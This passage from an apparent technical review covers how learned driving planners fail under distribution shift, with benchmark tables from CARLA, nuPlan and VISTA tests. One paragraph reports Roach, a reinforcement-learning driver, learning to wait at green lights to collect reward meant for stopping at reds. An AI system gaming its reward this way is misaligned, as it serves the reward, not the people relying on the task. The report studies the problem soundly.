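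Loosening the boundary may have a large effect. All five planners stayed within the loosened boundary in at least 97% of non-reactive scenarios. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the same planners on 411 scenarios from the same drone recordings, using PLUTO without its rule-based stage, and found that they kept to the drivable area in only 49 to 70% of scenarios. The two teams share members but chose their scenarios differently, so the looser boundary may not explain the whole gap. Their results on standing still agree much better, with the four planners in *G2DP* making enough progress in 44 to 69% of scenarios.

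CaRL's training also resembles the test. Its familiar scores match those of a version that Jaeger and colleagues tuned for nuPlan. They gave that version a reward that combines progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same 5:5:4:2 proportions as the nuPlan score. This tuning and twice as much simulated driving together raised the familiar score from 91.3 to 93.9. Nobody has shown how much the tuning helped in the new cities. Its similarity to the nuPlan score cannot alone explain CaRL's results there, because PDM-Closed also picks its paths by a score close to nuPlan's and still fell to 48.

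Other differences between CaRL and the imitation learners make the comparison harder to interpret. CaRL receives other road users' current speeds but not their past positions. When Yu and colleagues removed past positions from their own imitation-trained planner, its score on difficult reactive scenarios rose from 73.9 to 77.6, though it lost about a point in non-reactive traffic. This resembles the copycat problem and suggests that some of CaRL's robustness could come from its inputs. The benchmark includes only one reinforcement learner, and its designers acknowledge that they cannot yet separate the effects of the reward, the closed-loop training and the policy's flexibility.

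### Independent and correlated noise

The second test creates state drift directly. At every step, the simulator adds random errors to the planner's commands for acceleration and the rate at which the steering angle changes. With independent noise, it draws each error separately from a normal distribution with mean zero. At the highest noise level, the standard deviation σ is 1.5 metres per second squared for acceleration and 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second for steering.

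Correlated noise carries part of each error over to the next step. Canevaro and colleagues use an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards zero:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\theta x_k\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here *x* is the current error, Δ*t* is the length of a step, and ε is a fresh random number with standard deviation 1. The pull θ is 2 per second, so an error decays on average to 37% of its size after half a second.

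With nuPlan's ten steps per second, each new shock has a typical size of 0.32σ and keeps 80% of its strength from one step to the next. Its effects on the steering angle therefore add up to

$$0.32\,\sigma\,(1+0.8+0.64+\dots)=1.6\,\sigma$$

times the length of a step, whereas an independent error contributes σ once. For the same σ, correlated noise is only about half as large at any given moment, but over several seconds it turns the wheels about 1.6 times as far off course if nothing corrects it.

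Independent errors also tend to cancel, since a push to the right is as likely to follow a push to the left as another push to the left is. When the errors are correlated, the next few keep pushing left while the planner tries to steer back. The car then spends longer away from its intended path, where an imitation learner has fewer examples to guide it. Canevaro and colleagues compare the effect to a crosswind or a misaligned wheel, though either could last much longer than half a second. They present the noise as a stress test, not a model of real hardware.

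The table gives non-reactive scores without noise and at the highest noise level, where each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Planner | Familiar, no noise | Familiar, independent | Familiar, correlated | New, no noise | New, independent | New, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 23.1 |
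| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 68.6 |

On familiar roads, correlated noise lowered CaRL's score by 7 points and the imitation learners' scores by between 29 and 42. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the middle of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. The imitation learners had trained on artificially displaced positions, much as Pomerleau's network had, but this did not make them robust to the noise.

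Gaps in training data cannot explain all of the losses, because PDM-Closed learned nothing from demonstrations and still lost 22 points. Part of the loss must come from how hard it is to control a car under constant disturbance. CaRL had an advantage here too, because its training randomised its own acceleration and steering, which gave it practice with something like independent noise, and because it issues its commands without an intermediate path and controller.

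In Canevaro and colleagues' results, noise causes a smaller loss in new cities than on familiar roads, although they argue that it compounds the difficulty of a new city. PlanTF lost 11 points to correlated noise in the new cities and 42 on familiar roads, and the loss was smaller even as a share of its starting score. One likely reason is that a scenario already scoring zero cannot lose more points. Another is that the 3-metre boundary allows some of the drift that nuPlan's usual limit would penalise.

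### Reinforcement learning as a remedy

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives from the start of training, so its own actions determine which states it learns from. CaRL's network outputs a probability distribution over accelerations and steering angles, and during training CaRL samples each action from it. If a sampled action takes the car towards the kerb, the policy has to choose its next action from there.

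The reward tells the policy how well it did. In the basic version of CaRL, the reward at each step is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_j p_{t,j}-T$$

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for faults such as speeding, and *T* is a small extra penalty for the worst infractions. A collision ends the run, so a car that crashes after 40% of its route cannot earn the remaining 60 points, while one that recovers still can. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than expected slightly more likely, and then the updated policy drives again. CaRL learns from this reward and a great deal of simulation, without the expert that DAgger needs to label the states the learner reaches. The version tuned for nuPlan used a billion steps, or about three years of driving.

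A poorly chosen reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier reinforcement learner, and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach received reward for standing still at red lights, so it could safely collect more by waiting for the next red.

The simulator also limits what a policy can practise. CaRL trained on nuPlan's cities, where its own mistakes took it into new positions and speeds but not into crowds like those in the Munich recordings. It scored lowest in Munich in non-reactive traffic. Its training addresses state drift more directly than situation shift, so the noise results are stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than the results from new cities. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL against recorded and IDM traffic. Self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, would add more varied behaviour.

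*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), an earlier paper by researchers at Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The training objective mixed imitation of the recorded drivers with a reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the edge of the road. The researchers intended imitation to guide the policy where recordings were plentiful and the reward to take over where they were scarce.

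The researchers ranked ten-second scenarios by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. On the hardest 1%, plain behaviour cloning collided or left the road in 5.8% of scenarios, reinforcement learning alone in 4.3%, and closed-loop imitation in 4.2%. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in simulation and training compares its behaviour with that of human drivers. The combined method failed in 2.6% of these scenarios, 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Across all scenarios, the combined method showed no advantage. It failed in 2.8% and closed-loop imitation in 2.5%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

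The combined policy also gave up some progress for safety on the hardest scenarios. It covered 88% of the human drivers' distance, compared with 98% for behaviour cloning. Its main reward contained no term for progress, and adding a small one restored much of the distance without a large rise in failures. CaRL's reward puts far more weight on progress, and CaRL's main advantage in the new cities was that it kept moving.

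A weakness of these tests, shared by Shift & Drift's non-reactive mode, is that replayed vehicles did not react to the car. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. This happened in 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation. The test scenarios also came from the same city as the training data, so the study measured performance on rare events, not transfer to a new city.

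Other methods use a planner's mistakes or an explicit collision penalty, without training by reward from scratch. The method in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) collects a planner's errors in simulated driving and trains the planner on corrections for those from which it could still recover. On nuPlan's tests, this raised a middling planner to first or second place among the learned planners compared. Yu and colleagues instead leave the imitation-trained network unchanged and predict which patches of road other road users will occupy over the next three seconds. Their planner refines a random path in ten steps, and in the last two they push the path away from those patches and along the route. On their 411 drone scenarios, the planner avoided collisions in 81% and made enough progress in 75%, compared with 70% and 64% for the similarly built Diffusion Planner.

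## Unfamiliar obstacles on simulated roads

Shift & Drift could not separate the effects of the many differences between its new cities and the training cities. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues change one thing at a time. They can do this because CARLA lets them put a hay bale, a crocodile or a printed wall on the same stretch of road and run the same traffic past it.

CARLA is the most widely used simulator for closed-loop driving research, but its standard scenes are repetitive. For example, a parked car that juts into the lane is always in the same position, and construction sites use the same few objects. Developers usually train on the same kinds of scene that benchmarks such as Bench2Drive use for testing, so a high score may reflect memorization more than driving skill.

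### Pairs of routes

Fail2Drive's 200 routes average 219 metres and all lie in Town 13, a CARLA map of about 100 square kilometres with housing, industry and countryside. Half of the routes are ordinary, and each of these has an altered counterpart with the same location, road geometry, starting points and traffic.

Suppose a policy hits a van parked at an odd angle on a bend. The bend, the oncoming traffic or the van's angle could have caused the crash. If the same policy passes a normally parked van on the same bend in the same traffic, the angle is the likely cause. The comparison also accounts for a policy's familiarity with the map, since both routes in a Fail2Drive pair share that advantage. PlanT 2.0, one of the models tested, normally trains partly on data from Town 13. Its score on CARLA's long validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when it trained without that town (Gerstenecker,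 Geiger and Renz, 2025, *PlanT 2.0*).

Some pairs are closer matches than others. A construction site without cones is paired with one that has cones, so only the cones differ. But a road blocked by a wall is paired with the same road with nothing on it, so the drop in performance includes the difficulty of handling any blocked road as well as any effect of the wall's strange appearance.

The 17 kinds of altered scene fall into four categories:

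- **Behaviour:** the scene calls for an action that standard CARLA data rarely or never show, such as waiting at a blocked road.
- **Steering:** the car must go round an unfamiliar obstacle, or a familiar one in an unusual position.
- **Braking:** the thing that the car must brake for looks different. An animal crosses in place of a pedestrian, stickers cover part of a stop sign, or the car ahead brakes without brake lights.
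- **Robustness:** the scene contains something the car should ignore, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a photograph of a child on a bus stop.

Most of the braking changes are appearance shifts, and the behaviour changes are situation shifts. The steering changes are harder to classify because they require a familiar manoeuvre in response to an unfamiliar object.

### Results for seven learned models

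Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, with three runs per route. TCP is a small network with one front camera. UniAD, HiP-AD and Orion each use six cameras, and Orion passes the images to a large language model. SimLingo uses one front camera and a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. TransFuser++ combines camera and LiDAR data, while PlanT 2.0 receives true object positions from the simulator. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a rule-based expert for comparison.

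| Model | Ordinary routes | Altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

The learned models' average relative drop is 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Orion has the smallest drop, but it fails on nearly half of the ordinary routes, so its score has less room to fall and the small drop is not necessarily a good sign.

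Newer models score higher both before and after the shift. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports drops from 95.0% to 75.0% for BridgeDrive and from 93.3% to 70.7% for TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++. These relative drops of 21% and 24% are close to the average for the original seven models.

For the four strongest of the original models, Gerstenecker and colleagues break the results down by category. They use the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR):

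$$HM=\frac{2\cdot DS\cdot SR}{DS+SR}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that never succeeds scores zero even if its driving score is 60. The next table gives combined scores on the altered routes, with the relative change from the ordinary routes in brackets.

| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
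| Behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |
| Steering | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| Braking | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| Robustness | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |

The behaviour changes caused the largest drop in scores, mostly because the models started higher on those routes. Their final scores were about as low after the steering changes. Calculating back from the table gives scores of about 80 to 91 on the ordinary behaviour routes, many of which are plain road, but only 56 to 68 on the ordinary steering routes. The models already had trouble going round familiar obstacles.

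An unfamiliar object causes few problems when the car can drive on past it. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested fourteen objects, placed one at a time at the side of a CARLA road with about 8 metres left free. All five learned models and the rule-based expert in this test passed twelve of the objects cleanly in every run, including a dog house, a trampoline and a playground slide.

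Braking also carried over fairly well from pedestrians to unfamiliar obstacles, but not to everything in the car's path. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles, which the models often misclassified or missed. HiP-AD sometimes drew its pedestrian box around an animal's legs.

### The wall with a picture of a road

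In one behaviour scene, a wall blocks the whole road. It shows a full-size photograph of a road in four of the five cases and a brick pattern in the other. The car should stop and wait for 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the wall. The combined score of each of the four stronger models fell from about 100 to zero.

SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in the photograph. At another wall, it tried to change lanes and crashed. TransFuser++ also failed, although its LiDAR measures a flat surface straight ahead whatever the photograph shows.

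The photograph cannot fully explain the failures. A combined score of zero means that every run failed, including those at the brick wall. PlanT 2.0 also receives no camera images, so a picture could not have misled it. A more general cause is that the obstacles in the training data could always be passed, so having to wait at one was new to the models. The wall with the photograph therefore combines a shift in appearance with a shift in situation.

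Results on roads blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales, with no illusion involved, support this reading. TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its combined score and PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle blocking its path but still planned to drive at full speed, and hit it.

### The construction site without cones

In standard CARLA data, a construction site in the lane comes with a large warning sign and traffic cones, and the expert changes lanes to pass it. A policy could learn to change lanes when something blocks the lane, or to change lanes when there are cones. Both rules give the expert's action in every such frame, so the right rule has no lower training error than the wrong one.

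Shortcut learning means learning to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not make it right. The dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example is also a shortcut. Its link with braking broke because the policy took over the brakes, whereas here the link breaks because the scene changes.

Gerstenecker and colleagues separated the two rules by removing parts of the site. When they removed the cones but left the large sign in the lane, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to zero. When they removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. They conclude that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the pattern that a standard construction site makes in LiDAR data. That is plausible, but TransFuser++ scored only 33 on the standard site, so its drop to zero is weak evidence of what it relied on there.

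The same shortcut can trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might stand, and for a construction site that was not in its way.

Obstacles unlike anything in the standard scenes were even harder for the models. With large custom obstacles in the lane, clearly visible to both camera and LiDAR, the four models' combined scores were between 11 and 23. Many of these objects come from the same collection as CARLA's usual ones, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to be the main problem. The models seem to have learned to avoid specific objects without learning that a car needs empty road ahead of it.

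### Pedestrians walking in the lane

In another scene, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car, which should follow at a safe distance or overtake carefully. The models often came too close and hit the group when it paused. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87% of runs.

SimLingo slowed down in some of these runs, but not enough. In those runs, its written descriptions of the scene often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. Its training data has many examples of following a vehicle but few of following people on foot. The model seems to have used the nearest familiar pattern, following a vehicle, which leaves too small a margin for people who may stop without warning.

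The false descriptions may be a symptom of this problem rather than its cause. Ling and colleagues added a small switch to SimLingo that turns off the text on frames where it is unlikely to help. The success rate rose from 55% to 59% on Fail2Drive's altered routes and from 79% to 84% on its ordinary ones, so the relative drop from ordinary to altered routes stayed at about 30%.

### What PlanT 2.0 shows

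PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the seven on ordinary routes and the largest relative drop. Poor detection can't be the cause, because the planner receives a privileged list of objects as input. This list is also easy to edit. In their earlier study of the planner, Gerstenecker and colleagues edited one entry at a time and recorded how the planned path or speed changed.

When a construction site was moved from the car's lane to the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around the place where the site usually stands. When the car was placed closer to the site than in the training data, the planned lane change kept much the same shape and ran into the obstacle. The expert's lane changes were all very similar, and the planner had apparently memorised their shape.

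Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the policy also uses the car's own heading as a shortcut. The expert pulls out to pass an obstacle only when there is no oncoming traffic, so in the training data a car already at an angle to its lane has a clear road. They rotated the car in four scenes where oncoming traffic made overtaking unsafe. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The training data contained only successful drives, with no examples of the expert starting to overtake and then abandoning the attempt.

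These faults come from the recordings, so a better camera would not remove them. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles, timings and expert manoeuvres. Their training already included slightly shifted and rotated positions, much like Pomerleau's, but these only weakened the heading shortcut.

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of only some objects, however. Its input excludes roadside fences, which it repeatedly hit when making room for oncoming cars. The published version also leaves out pedestrians who are standing still. If the Fail2Drive tests kept that setting, a group that stopped in the lane would have been missing from the planner's input, and those collisions would be weak evidence about its decisions. The only static objects in its training data came from construction sites, so it had little chance to learn about obstacles in general.

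### The rule-based expert

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite, an existing rule-based CARLA expert, specifically to handle the new scenes, and they use it to check that each altered route can be driven. Its success rate fell by only 1.8%, which is evidence that the routes are drivable but not that hand-written rules generalise to unfamiliar scenes.

Bulat and colleagues tested the extended expert outside the benchmark by placing a vending machine between 0.49 and 0.68 metres into the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres free. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. It is scripted to avoid obstacles by shifting its route sideways around objects that the program has on record. HiP-AD, a learned model, passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs.

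The same caution applies to systems that add hand-written skills to a learned model. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left SimLingo's network unchanged and added separate programs for tasks such as passing obstacles and timing a merge. With programs not yet revised on Fail2Drive, the average success rate over ordinary and altered routes rose from 67% to 80%. It reached 92% after the researchers revised the programs using the benchmark's own scenes. Only the 80% measures performance on unfamiliar scenes, and the system also gave SimLingo LiDAR-based detection, which it normally lacks.

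### Further training on the policy's own mistakes

A model can also improve on these scenes without training on them. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) started with a version of SimLingo and let it drive CARLA's standard training routes while an expert supplied corrections, as in DAgger.

The expert, PDM-Lite, may not be able to prevent a collision, because it mostly responds to other road users by braking along a fixed path. Zhong and colleagues took the moments just before the policy's collisions and simulated what would happen if the car followed PDM-Lite's actions from there. In about 30% of these samples, the car was still heading for a collision. Training on those samples would teach the policy to imitate actions that don't prevent the collision.

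Zhong and colleagues' method changes the expert in three ways. When braking alone would not prevent a crash, the expert also tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 0.2 metres, up to 3 metres, and keeps the first that avoids a collision and stays within the permitted lane limits. It takes control near the last moment when such a path exists, so the policy reaches dangerous positions but the recording still includes a manoeuvre that avoids the crash. The expert also plans using only the road users within the policy's camera view, because the policy cannot learn to react to a car it cannot detect. Zhong and colleagues collected about 51,000 samples and mixed them with the original data for further training.

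The success rate on Fail2Drive's altered routes rose from 55% to 66%, while on ordinary routes it rose only from 79.3% to 80.0%. The relative drop from ordinary to altered routes therefore shrank from 31% to 17.5%. The table gives combined scores on the altered routes.

| Category | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 31.2 | 62.0 | +30.8 |
| Steering | 45.9 | 51.3 | +5.4 |
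| Braking | 71.1 | 81.2 | +10.1 |
| Robustness | 86.8 | 80.7 | −6.1 |

The largest gain came in the behaviour category. The new policy succeeded on 80% of the routes where vehicles or hay bales blocked the road, although it had never trained on that scene. Zhong and colleagues suggest that examples from just before a collision, which were rare in SimLingo's original data, taught it to slow down more generally when its path is not clear.

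Because of this habit, the policy now tends to be overcautious near construction sites beside the road, where its success rate was 60%, compared with 100% on the matching ordinary routes. Its success rate was still only 30% with custom obstacles and 20% with the wall. In one failure, it seemed to respond to the wall only at close range, and it braked too little to stop in time.

Part of the improvement may come from a newer language model. Zhong and colleagues replaced the one in SimLingo, but the Fail2Drive scores they use for comparison match those of the original SimLingo. SimLingo did about equally well on Bench2Drive with either language model, so the effect is probably small.

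A separate comparison on Bench2Drive supports the changes to the expert. Ordinary DAgger with PDM-Lite raised the success rate only from 66.4% to 66.7%. The full method reached 73.5%, although its expert has a lower success rate than PDM-Lite (82% against 92%).

### Limits of evidence from CARLA

Many of these results come from few drives. The published success rates are consistent with five pairs for most kinds of scene and ten for the rest. RoG-DAgger's 20% at the wall would then be one success in five, and PlanT 2.0's collapse without cones may come from only one or two routes. The category averages are more reliable than the results for single scenes.

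Repeating a test does not always give the same result. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same traffic seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged.

A model can also get a higher driving score for making the wrong decision. Bulat and colleagues placed two parked cars in a corridor, leaving too little room to pass safely or none at all. SimLingo pushed through every time, making contact, and averaged 52.2, while the three models that always stopped, including the expert, averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by removing a complete blockage after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can still finish. Fail2Drive's combined score also falls to zero if a model never succeeds.

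Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's images are only partly realistic and that success there does not guarantee success on real roads, but they argue that it is a necessary first step. This claim seems too strong for a policy trained on real images, which might do badly in CARLA simply because the images look artificial.

Real roadworks are also far more varied than CARLA's, so a policy trained on real recordings might not come to depend on cones in the same way. But it can learn other shortcuts. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares models trained on drives from the test locations with models trained on geographically separate data. One location, a wide junction in Boston, has no lane markings to guide a model, and all the training drives there took the same path across. Two models trained on those drives followed that path. When the same two designs were trained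 without data from the area, one turned right, out of the drivable area, and the other drifted to the left.

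## Pretrained visual features at night, in snow and in cities

Many of Fail2Drive's hardest scenes required behaviour that was missing from the training data. On a dark or snowy road, the training data often include the right steering, but the road looks different. Transfer learning may help there because it can supply features from a network trained on a much wider range of images than the driving data contain.

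### Encoders and driving heads

Developers first train an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into features. *S2Planner* (2026) reports that DINOv3, the encoder its planner is built on, was trained on 1.7 billion images. The DINO encoders learn from images without labels, CLIP learns to match images with text, and BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to a language model. Researchers call such large, general networks foundation models.

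Developers then attach a head, a smaller network that maps the features to steering and speed, and train it on driving data. The policy becomes

$$\pi(o)=h_v\big(g_B(o)\big)$$

where *g* is the encoder with weights *B*, and *h* is the head with weights *v*. If the developers freeze the encoder, *B* keeps its pretrained values and training changes only *v*. If they fine-tune it, training changes both. Fine-tuning can adapt the features to details that matter in traffic, such as the colour of a distant signal, but it can also undo part of what the encoder learned earlier.

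### How fine-tuning can damage features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning a pretrained encoder with freezing it and training a simple head, using ten image-classification datasets. Fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training data, averaging 85% against 83%, but less accurate on shifted images, averaging 59% against 66%.

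An invented example, simplified from their argument, shows how this can happen. Suppose two numbers describe a bend: *x*₁ is the evidence from lane paint by day, and *x*₂ is the evidence from reflectors at night. The correct steering is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and the head multiplies it by *v*. All the training drives are by day, so *x*₂ is always zero in training.

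With a frozen encoder, training sets *v* to 2, which also gives the right steering at night. Fine-tuning from *v* = 0 adjusts *v* and *b*₁ together until their product is 2, and with small steps they end at about 1.25 and 1.6. The daytime data don't change *b*₂, which stays at 1. At night the policy therefore multiplies *x*₂ by 1.25 instead of 2 and turns too little, although its daytime error is zero.

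Kumar and colleagues recommend training the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, *v* would already be 2 when fine-tuning began, so no error would remain to correct and *b*₁ would stay at 1. In their experiments, this order beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 on shifted ones. They also found that fine-tuning could do better than a frozen encoder when the pretrained features were weaker or the shift was small.

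Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, found similar damage in driving. They used an image generator to repaint 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk and motion blur, while keeping the layout of each scene nearly unchanged. Two versions of a planner, one with a frozen DINOv3 encoder and one with the same encoder fine-tuned, both scored 86.4 on the original images. On the repainted images, the frozen version scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned version 79.9. But the fine-tuned version was slightly ahead on NAVSIM's standard test, so a developer who ran only that test would have chosen the more fragile planner. The repainting changes almost nothing but appearance, since the added snow does not make the road slippery and the human path used for comparison stays the same.

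Freezing works only if the pretrained features are good enough. In *FROST-Drive*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran open-loop tests on Waymo recordings of rare events and scored planned paths out of 10 for how close they stayed to the human driver's. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet scored 7.39 when frozen, while a fine-tuned encoder of the same size scored 7.79. An encoder from a much larger vision-language model scored 8.17 frozen and 8.13 fine-tuned. That difference is tiny, but the frozen version's path was also closer to the human's over five seconds, at an average distance of 1.88 metres compared with 2.19 for the fine-tuned version.

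Research on robots also suggests that there is a middle ground between freezing pretrained features and fine-tuning them without constraint. Kachaev (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, found that training vision-language models to control robots degraded their visual features. Yet in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), a model with frozen features succeeded on only 43.1% of tasks, compared with 61.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The best result, 71.9%, came from fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original features and a second term that linked the robot's motions to verbal descriptions.

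### Negative transfer

Damaged features can still be better than none. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, both approaches beat training from scratch. Negative transfer is a worse outcome, in which data from the source domain leave a model less accurate in the target domain than it would have been without them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it by the condition

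$$R_T\big(A(S,T)\big)>R_T\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

Here *A* is the training method, *S* and *T* are the source and target data, and *R* is the expected error in the target domain. Both sides use the same method, so the comparison does not mix the effect of the source data with the effect of a change in method.

Suppose a developer has 50 hours of driving recordings from Britain and adds 1,000 hours from Germany. The German recordings contain useful examples of braking and following, but also many turns into the wrong lane for Britain. If the same training method produces a policy that drives better in Britain without the German data, the transfer is negative. The outcome also depends on how much British data the developer has. With no labelled British recordings, a policy trained without the German data would be close to random, so adding that data could hardly make it worse. With 5,000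 hours of British recordings, even a small difference between the countries might make the German data harmful.

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty countermeasures, including ways to estimate how similar two domains are before combining them. The 2018 paper's method gives less weight to source examples that would be unlikely in the target domain. Those weights are easier to estimate with some labelled target data, but none is available when adapting from unlabelled recordings.

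### Driving through real recordings in VISTA

The night, snow and city results below come from VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real roads. The simulator, described in *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021), first calculates where the policy's last command has taken the car. It then finds the recorded frame nearest to that position, projects the frame into three dimensions and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint. A policy can therefore drift from the recorded path and still receive a realistic image. Pomerleau shifted single frames in much the same way, but VISTA does this continuously, so it can run closed-loop tests.

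During training, a controller with access to the car's true position supplies the correct steering, including from off-centre starts. Amini and colleagues tested the trained policies on a real car, starting it up to 2 metres from the middle of the lane and up to 30 degrees off heading. Camera policies trained in VISTA recovered in 90% of attempts, compared with 27% for policies that had only imitated the recordings, although the imitation policies had lower open-loop error.

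VISTA can redraw only what the original camera recorded nearby, so parts of the image turn black when a simulated car strays far from the middle of the lane. Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023) found in *Drive Anywhere* that their policy had learned to use these black areas as a cue for steering back, which would not exist on a real road.

### Changing one, two or three factors

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses VISTA to study five factors: scene (countryside or city), season, weather, time of day, and type of other road user (cars or animals). Its main models trained on 14 recordings of country roads on dry summer days with cars. The 15 test environments differ from these conditions in one, two or three factors. For example, a snowy winter day differs in two factors, season and weather.

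Two of the models learned to drive without pretrained features. One is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small areas of the image, and the other is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to the others. Three more models used a small transformer head on frozen DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2 features. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

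| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Vision transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Transformer with DINO | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

The convolutional network and the plain transformer both scored 100% in the training environment, so a developer could not have predicted the gap between them elsewhere from those scores. Changing the type of network added 17 points, and pretrained features added another 27 to 31. Giving the plain transformer 16 successive frames instead of one lowered its average to 49.2% and its success rate in familiar conditions to 61%. De Haan and colleagues' work on past inputs suggests one reason, but the study does not test for it.

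Each episode lasts only 200 steps, less than seven seconds of driving, so a model can score 100% without handling a junction or waiting in a queue.

### What the pretrained features repaired

Averaged across models, success fell by about 31% from the countryside to the city, by about 31% from day to night, and by about 10% when animals replaced cars. Pretraining helped much more with some shifts than with others. With BLIP-2 features, success on country roads was still 92.1% at night and 99.1% in snow, but it fell to 60.6% in the city on a dry day.

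*Drive Anywhere* found the same pattern with an earlier version of the method and episodes of about 20 seconds. A convolutional network without pretraining drove for an average of 30% of the allotted time on country roads at night, 14% in snow and 55% in the city by day. Frozen BLIP-2 features raised these figures to 89%, 96% and 62%. Features from a vision-only transformer did somewhat less well at night and in snow but reached 77% in the city, so language pretraining was not always an advantage.

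Part of the explanation is probably that pretrained features handle changes of appearance, while cities also bring unfamiliar layouts. But if the streets were alike, layout alone cannot explain why the BLIP-2 model did better in the city at night (84.8%) and in rain (80.7%) than on a dry day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights make edges easier to see at night. The streets may also have differed, since VISTA replays separate recordings for each condition and cannot show a daytime street at night. *The Constant Eye* avoids this problem by repainting the same scenes.

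### Do the factors make each other worse?

Success rates with each of the three kinds of pretrained features were higher after three changes than after two. The tests with one and two changes included city streets on a dry day, the hardest setting for BLIP-2, but the tests with three did not, so the increase doesn't show that a third change helped. Without that setting, BLIP-2's average success rate after two changes would be 91.6%, higher than its 89.8% after three.

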